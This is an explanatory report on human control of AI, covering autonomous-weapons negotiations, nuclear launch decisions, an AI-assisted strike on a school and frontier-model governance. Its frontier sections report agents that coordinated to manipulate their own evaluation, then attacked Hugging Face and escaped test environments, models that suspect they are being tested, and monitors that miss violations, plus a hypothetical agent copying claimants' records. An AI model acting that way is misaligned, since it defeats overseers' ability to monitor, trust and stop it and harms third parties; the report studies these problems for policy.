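Critics sometimes read the term more strictly than Roff and Moyes do. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that it implies constant, analytical decision-making by a human. Roff and Moyes let people exercise much of their control in advance, by choosing where and for how long a weapon operates.

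### One drone, two answers

The United States instead requires designers to make autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon set this policy in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. It requires training and realistic testing, and senior officials must review a weapon before development and again before use. Some systems, such as those that defend ships against incoming missiles, are exempt from this review.

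US officials have explained that no fixed level of human judgement over the use of force counts as "appropriate", and that such judgement is different from control over the weapon. A commander exercises judgement by deciding why, when and where to use the weapon.

A hypothetical drone circles over a square of land 20 kilometres across for up to six hours and dives at anything that transmits like an air-defence radar. It has no radio link because the enemy would jam one.

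The directive might well allow a commander to launch the drone if engineers have tested it against the enemy's radars, intelligence shows no civilians nearby, and the drone reliably stays inside the square and shuts down after six hours. The commander would then have made an informed judgement about the use of force.

An advocate of meaningful human control would probably refuse. Nobody knows which radar the drone will hit, or what will be next to that radar in the fifth hour. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could get from the edge of the square to the middle in 15 minutes, so the commander's information about who is there would soon be out of date, and nobody could call the drone back.

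The Pentagon's best reply is that no one can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the drone searches for targets for hours. If the commander sent the drone over open sea for 20 minutes, against warships that crews had just seen there, both formulas might permit the launch. So the two formulas differ mostly in how much they allow to change between a person's decision and the explosion. The American formula lets the commander and the officials who reviewed the weapon decide that.

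### What the UN experts drafted

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an "instrument", and left open whether that would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

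The most detailed public version of its work is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025. (The initials stand for the group and for "lethal autonomous weapon systems".) The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. It would ban them where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and recommends that states:

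- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
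- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The experts also recommended measures against automation bias, which experiments have found even among trained professionals.

The draft borrows much from meaningful human control but sets no numbers, so the drone's six hours would count as a limit on duration just as 20 minutes would. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall would pass if it destroyed itself at the end. The draft therefore gives a commander a list of things to limit but does not settle the dispute about the drone.

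According to Bruun and colleagues, most states endorsed the phrase in 2025, and most agreed that the control a weapon needs depends on where and how people use it. They disagreed about whether the law requires that control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the laws of war already implicitly require human judgement and control. The United States considered human judgement and control useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not a legal requirement. On the American view, a state that found another way to avoid unlawful strikes would not need any particular form of human control. Governments could make the same argument under the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which commits them to results but lets them choose how to achieve them.

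### The final fifteen hours

The expert group adopted its report in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the announcement that 128 countries had agreed.

Several safeguards seem to have disappeared just before that. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). In the last 15 hours of talks, they also deleted wording that AI weapons must operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to Yu (*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations (NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026).

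Austria's delegate partly confirmed this in public the following week, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the automatic transcript, the delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations.

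The requirement for control survived in some form. At the same meeting, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed it among the agreed elements, along with a specification of how people exercise it. But in the transcripts, both in den Bosch and Turkey's delegate call it "control and human judgement", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". If the adopted text has the new order, a government could argue that only the judgement must be human.

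Some governments read the requirement narrowly from the start. On the last day of the talks, Turkey said that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told the later meeting that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but that each state should choose its form. A separate United Nations transcript shows that another delegation had argued during the talks that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. If each state chooses its own form of control, investigators may find that nobody had enough control to be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

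The definition ended up fairly strong. Shortly before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon falls outside it if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. The hypothetical drone would fall under the definition because its commander names only a class, air-defence radars, and the drone picks the individual target. In an August working paper for the group, the ICRC had urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition (ICRC, 2026).

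Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

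Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to start, and the peace organisation WILPF counted over 70 by the end of a session in March 2026. During the review conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). These counts measure slightly different things, since the 42 had not specified that the result should be binding.

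Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed, so this is one side's account:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backs negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" is on the table as an alternative to "negotiate".
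3. On Friday night, the protocol becomes an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposes to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" has become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide on its legal form afterwards. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, Jurist reports. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the United States and Russia can still veto a binding result in 2028, and nothing in the new mandate gives them a reason to change their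 positions.

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues cite the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as precedents, since both came about outside the UN. A treaty made that way could define human control much more strictly. It would not bind states that stayed out, and Lex International names the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. The treaty might still influence such states if their allies refused to operate alongside weapons it banned.

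### Votes in New York and a summit in Spain

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. It has adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons every December since 2023:

| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. October votes normally take place in committee, before the full Assembly decides, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

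The vote totals have barely changed since 2024, but the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third, joining Russia. The resolutions are not binding. They express concern and call for consultations and further work, so a government can support them while opposing a treaty or any other new law.

Support was much lower at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in 2023. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the summit's 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not, although both had endorsed the first summit's call to action. The principles are voluntary and cover all military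 uses of AI, including software that only advises commanders, which the Geneva text largely leaves out.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The United States and China do agree that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

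Governments easily agree on human control over nuclear launches because launch decisions are rare, a head of state usually makes them, and no government gains much by handing them to software. None of these conditions holds for a drone crew that faces hundreds of possible targets a day.

Both commitments are political statements with no inspections, and Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to either. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, so an AI system could still analyse the satellite data, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the responses before the president decides.

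Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and has heard that the system is 99.99% accurate, could easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. If the president then ordered a launch, the decision would be entirely human, but it would probably be a response to a false alarm.

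In September 1983, a satellite system alerted the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of so few missiles, and partly because ground radar, an independent source, did not confirm them. The three Western powers' promise of human involvement in "informing" decisions comes closest to protecting this kind of check, but they did not specify what the people involved must be able to verify.

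### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. In the first 24 hours of the war, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Newsweek reported these facts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

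The cause is less certain. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

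Amodei and the press could both be right, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the system that proposed the target. Palantir could also be right, if its software correctly processed a record that was years out of date.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of how hard checking them would have been. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. The real number of teams is not public, and planners probably prepared many targets well before the war, so the reviews may have been longer. But more time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the outdated record. The reviewer also needs a second source to compare it with, such as a recent image of the building.

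If the reports are accurate, having a human make the final decision was not enough in Minab. That satisfies a rule about who decides, such as UNESCO's principle that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. But it doesn't ensure that the person knows what is inside the building, which is the first thing advocates of meaningful human control ask for. The American formula could also have required more, since judgement based on old intelligence is hardly "appropriate". Whether it did in practice depends on what the reviewers saw and how long they had, and the Pentagon has published neither.

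The Geneva text would probably not have applied. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes a targeting system whose proposals a person approves. A military could therefore comply with the whole text while its staff approved AI-generated targets faster than anyone could check them. The general laws of war still apply and require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. For a building on a list that planners have had for months, that would normally include looking at a new photograph.

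## What would it take to keep the most capable AI models under human control?

No developer can yet guarantee that a frontier model will do what people intend. Human control over these models therefore depends on limiting what they can access, noticing when they go wrong and being able to stop them, including inside the company that builds them. In late 2026 governments and companies signed several legally non-binding texts on this. Only the Paris Declaration commits developers to having a way to shut down their models. The EU has binding rules, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to models still in testing.

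### What a finished output leaves out

Suppose the company behind the benefits software asks an AI agent to correct how the software reads gaps in employment records. The agent works for six hours, takes 200 steps and hands over a short piece of code that works. An engineer checks the code and finds nothing wrong with it. She doesn't see that at step 40, hours before there was any output to check, the agent did harm by copying 10,000 claimants' records to an outside testing service because it had too little test data.

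Errors also add up over a long task. If each of 200 steps has an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real agents often notice and correct their own mistakes, so they may do much better. But an error rate that would be excellent for a single benefits decision can be poor for a task with hundreds of steps.

The engineer could instead approve every step. At a minute each, that would take her three hours and twenty minutes, and by the hundredth step she would probably be clicking "accept" without much thought, like a caseworker with 120 files to close.

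Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, proposed a middle course in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance first published in January 2026. The agency says organisations should decide in advance when an agent must wait for a person's approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and for actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or permanently deleting files. It also suggests a check when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its task.

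Under these criteria, the agent would have had to ask before copying the claimants' records. The engineer might get three requests in six hours instead of 200, and could consider each one. The agency also recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data from the start. This is safer still, because an agent that can't open the real records can't copy them, even if the engineer isn't paying attention.

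The approach depends on someone working out beforehand which actions are dangerous. That is fairly easy for payments and deletions, but much harder when each step looks harmless and only the combination does damage, or when the agent is doing research whose next step nobody can predict.

### When the output is another AI model

At the leading companies, agents now do much of the research that goes into the next model. The AI Security Institute (2026), a British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about this on 29 November, citing figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). At OpenAI, each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start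 of the year, according to a German summary of the letter (ai-monitor, 2026, *#waskannschonpassieren*).

People checking a new model have no equivalent of the claimant's file, which a caseworker can compare with a refusal. A flaw from the model's training may appear only in situations nobody thought to test, and by the time it does, the company may be using the model to build and test its successor.

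AI agents also produce far more work than people can read. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people looked at about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take one person more than nine years. If 1% of them showed something serious and staff picked 50 at random, they would have a 60% chance of missing all the serious ones. Staff presumably read the most worrying transcripts first, which improves the odds, but then they probably rely on software to rank them.

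Companies therefore use AI to check AI, but this also has weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the known safety violations when the Institute had it review transcripts of another model's work, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning. Similarly, an explanation did little to help clinicians in the hospital experiment see that the AI was wrong.

Testing before release is meant to catch problems that monitoring misses. But if a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behavior doesn't show whether it will behave as well in actual use. In 85% of the Institute's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested.

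One failure has already happened outside the laboratory. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

### How sure is the Institute?

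The claims in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) are not all equally well supported. The letter states that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers want. This is a claim about the current state of research, and a single working method would refute it.

They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

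The directors believe that, without a change of course, AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. This prediction got the most attention, but it is also the least certain of the three claims, and the directors "remain highly uncertain" about it. A government could doubt it and still have good reason to act on the other two, because people need to be able to stop a model if they can't ensure that it behaves, however fast the next one arrives.

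### Four texts in eleven weeks

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. The call states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The United States, China and India had not signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

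On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day. The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027.

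The Dumfries House Principles came out of talks between King Charles III and technology companies. The Ditchley Foundation, the British organisation that ran the talks, published the ten principles on 4 December and announced them in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed up to them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

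| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is overseen** | Frontier models, mainly before deployment | Frontier models throughout their life cycle | AI systems and how developers manage their risks | The development and use of AI |
| **By whom** | Companies, independent evaluators and governments; perhaps an international institution | Developers, national authorities and independent evaluators | Developers, governments and independent experts | Humans, not further specified in Ditchley's summary |
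| **Testing before release** | Yes, "mandatory" | Implied by evaluation across the life cycle | Not specified | Not in Ditchley's summary |
| **Outside evaluation** | Yes, with enough access to assess the risks | Yes, with qualifications | Yes | Not in Ditchley's summary |
| **Incident reporting** | Yes, shared | Yes, with the mechanism left open | Yes, and quickly | Not in Ditchley's summary |
| **Shutdown** | No | Yes, including during training and internal use | People can "step in" | Human control, with no mechanism in Ditchley's summary |

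The September call is the most explicit about testing before release. In it, leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing, but they did not promise laws requiring it. A company could therefore make the tests mandatory under its own policy and later change that policy. The term "pre-deployment" is also ambiguous. ai-monitor reports that the strongest models are used internally for months before the public sees them. A company might not count that use as deployment. The Paris signatories avoided this ambiguity by referring to the whole life cycle.

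**Outside evaluation.** The September call asks companies to give evaluators the access they need to the model. In Paris, all the signatories committed to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own paragraph is weaker, because they will support such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company satisfied with its present arrangements could probably sign this without changing anything.

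The Paris signatories want companies and governments to share timely information about serious "AI control incidents" and about warning signs that come before serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly. Neither text sets a deadline like the AI Act's 15 days for serious incidents with high-risk systems.

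**Shutdown.** In the Paris Declaration, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt any model operations "within their control", even during training and internal use. The commitment therefore covers the period when agents are helping to build the next model, before any customer or product regulator is involved. This goes well beyond the G7's Hiroshima code, which asks developers to reduce risks but not to make sure that someone can stop a model.

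However, the declaration gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company might argue that a mechanism that only restricts a model is enough. The declaration also doesn't specify what would trigger a shutdown or who may order one. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have both released such models and can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

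Burnham's guardrail on control is that AI should do what we want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The Institute's letter, published the same afternoon, suggests that nobody can promise the first part. The second is more realistic, and the Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal says is on 14–15 December.

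The Dumfries principles are the most general. Developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", as LaCasse quotes them. Humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). But responsibility isn't the same as control, and an employee, like the operators at Three Mile Island, could be blamed for an agent she had no real chance of supervising. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers must still put them into practice, including by being "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out.

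### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to the same limit as for high-risk systems, normally 3% of worldwide turnover.

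The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires their providers to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Article 55 does not expressly require an off switch. The Commission can take a model off the European market, which would hurt its provider financially, but the provider could keep using the model in its own research in California.

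It is disputed whether the Act applies to that research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' internal testing beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The question may soon matter in practice, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

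The Act's wording supports the companies if the agents ran on unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawmakers had a sensible reason for this exclusion, since a university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment.

The Commission could also argue that Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and that the word "development" would have little effect if the law did not apply before release. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent breaking out of a test.

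The Commission should have a good case if the agents used a model that the company already sold in Europe, because it would be hard to call that work pre-market research. Its case is much weaker if the model was unreleased. No court has ruled on this, and until one does, a company can reasonably doubt that EU law applies to a model during the months when only its own staff and agents use it.

Other governments have less formal power. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the United States, a White House task force and leading developers have agreed on deadlines for earlier commitments. Companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees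 by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing these deadlines are unknown.

### Can anyone check that control works?

Nobody can yet verify that a frontier model is under control, which is a problem for all of these promises. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models have become so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe no one is watching. The researcher expects that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without constraints, and that models will increasingly seem safe even when they aren't. The 85% figure from the Institute's tests supports at least the first part of this argument. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, also consider today's tools for measuring AI safety inadequate, but they want researchers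 to build better ones.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, agree that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible. They conclude that governments and companies should regulate the use of AI and its consequences. A similar case can be made for the Paris commitments. An inspector can't see what a model would do in every situation, but she can check facts about people, computers and records, such as whether the company is able to stop the model, whether outsiders have tested it and whether incidents get reported.

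Shutdown is the easiest of these to check. An authority could ask a company to halt every agent on its internal platform and time how long that takes. If it took 20 minutes and each agent acted once every ten seconds, 30,000 agents could take up to 3.6 million more steps before the last one stopped. A result like that might lead the company to build a faster switch. The switch should cut off computing power and access to other systems, because nobody can guarantee that a model will obey an instruction to stop.

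A drill like this shows that people can stop the agents once they decide to, but in July OpenAI didn't know it had anything to stop. A company that does notice a problem may still hesitate, because it could lose days of research by halting its agents while its competitors carry on. An authority could at least check whether the company has named someone who is allowed to order a shutdown without asking the people responsible for the release date.

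Evaluations give stronger evidence of what a model can do than of how reliably it will behave. A model that breaks into a test network has clearly shown that it can do so, but good behavior in 1,000 test runs proves much less. By a standard statistical rule, if the runs are independent, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. For 30,000 agents each doing one task a day, this could mean up to about 90 failures a day. That limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests.

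Evaluations also go out of date. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. At that pace, a model released a year after a test could handle tasks more than five times as long. Results from different countries are also hard to compare. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common methods between the British institute and its American counterpart. The Paris signatories promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which should make comparison easier.

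An authority can enforce incident reporting by comparing the date of an incident with the date of the report and punishing a company that knowingly delayed. That only works if someone noticed the incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked the government what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

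Authorities could test whether companies notice incidents by adapting the method that the Global Privacy Assembly recommends for caseworkers, planting known violations among an agent's transcripts and counting how many the company finds. The Institute's result of 19% missed comes from a very similar test. These counts would be more informative than a description of the monitoring system. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but these describe the tests and measures that developers *intend* to use.

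An authority can verify that a company is able to stop its agents within a minute and finds four out of five planted violations, but it can't verify that the next model will behave. A company should therefore decide what to let its agents do based on how much damage the violations it misses could cause. If it misses one in five, it could reasonably let agents write code that engineers test before anyone uses it, but it would have a much weaker case for letting them train the next model unsupervised over a weekend.

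## Why have governments not agreed on one requirement?

Governments disagree more about who may require human control of AI, and who should bear the cost, than about whether people should have that control. American, Chinese and European officials have all endorsed human oversight or human control in some form. But the United States wants each country to rely on its own existing rules, while the EU has written binding duties. Britain wants international principles before it passes its own law, and a group of mostly smaller states wants to explore an international institution.

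### What the G20 agreed in Chapel Hill

The clearest record of what the large economies will accept together dates from 2 September 2026. Ministers of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under the American presidency and issued a statement on innovation and a list of policies, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that all G20 members backed the principles, but the ministers spoke only for those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

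Neither the statement nor the principles mention human oversight or human control. The statement uses "human-centric" three times, always about innovation or adoption (G20, 2026), and the principles never use the word "human". The ministers acknowledged the older G20 AI Principles, which the group adapted from the OECD's in 2019 and which mention a "capacity for human determination". They neither withdrew that commitment nor added to it.

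Much of the statement is about offices like the benefits office. The ministers want to pilot AI in public services, measure the results and expand the uses that work. They wrote that this depends on several conditions, including good data, secure networks, skilled staff and "transparent institutional accountability". A benefits office could meet all of them without anyone reading a claimant's file before the software refused her claim. The pilot would detect wrongful refusals only if the government chose to measure them.

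The Carolina Principles come closest to oversight in their provision for supervised trials. Governments can exempt a new technology from some rules while it runs in a "supervised environment", and should consider approving such trials faster because they carry less risk. Supervision is therefore a reason to relax the rules during a trial, and nothing in the principles calls for it to continue once the product is on sale.

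The ministers also expect competition to let consumers decide which AI models best meet their needs. That is plausible for someone choosing a writing assistant, but the woman with the gap in her employment record didn't choose the software that misread it, and she can't take her claim to a competing benefits office.

### The American case for existing rules

Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules, write new ones only to fill gaps, and weigh the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the meeting that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to TechRepublic.

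There is a good argument against a single requirement. An aviation regulator knows how long a pilot needs to take over from an autopilot, and a medical regulator knows what a radiologist can check. Neither learns anything new from a general duty of "effective" oversight, and the EU is still waiting for the technical standards that would make its own duty more precise. Existing law may also already cover the harm. A claimant who can appeal against a wrongful refusal can do so whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake.

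The G20 ministers also favoured standards based on outcomes. For example, a regulator could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and let the office choose between more caseworkers and better software. This is a serious alternative to requiring a person in the loop, because human overseers miss many errors and an office can't meet the limit by having someone click "accept".

The argument is much weaker for frontier models. An unreleased model doesn't belong to a sector, so no sector regulator is responsible for it. The Carolina Principles allow new rules where existing law can't deal with something novel, and an unreleased frontier model looks like such a case.

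The US government has in practice treated a voluntary framework for AI models as a licensing requirement. An executive order of June 2026 called for the framework, which would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

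The US government kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days, which no international body has the power to do. The American objection must therefore be to letting anyone else require oversight, rather than to state oversight itself.

In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Other governments therefore have little way of knowing what American officials tested or why they let a model go on sale. The framework also rests on an executive order, so the next president could drop it.

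### Brussels legislated first, London wants to negotiate first

An authority or a court can enforce a binding duty against a company that would rather not comply, which it cannot do with a voluntary code or an unpublished framework. The EU can also argue that one law is easier for companies than 27 national ones. But it has postponed its high-risk rules, which gives American officials an example of how hard a general requirement is to put into practice. The delay is evidence about the details of the rules and only a weak argument against having the duty.

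The EU could accept the Carolina Principles and keep its AI Act because the ministers wrote that governments should rely on "existing legal frameworks where possible", which in Europe now include the Act. The US government can read the same sentence as a case against new AI regulators. TechRepublic reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, pointed to the risks from rogue AI models and said that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

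Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law in Britain, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham argues governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) describes him as offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal.

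Britain could reasonably negotiate before legislating. A British law on its own would reach only part of a mostly American and Chinese industry, and companies could delay releases in Britain or move research elsewhere. An early law might also clash with whatever the G20 agrees later.

Britain would be asking other countries to accept safeguards that its own law doesn't yet require, which weakens its case. This gap has existed for a long time. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, describes how governments asked existing regulators to supervise the use of AI and chose not to regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to address this but had not done so when the history was published. An international agreement could take years to close the gap.

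### The states that want an institution

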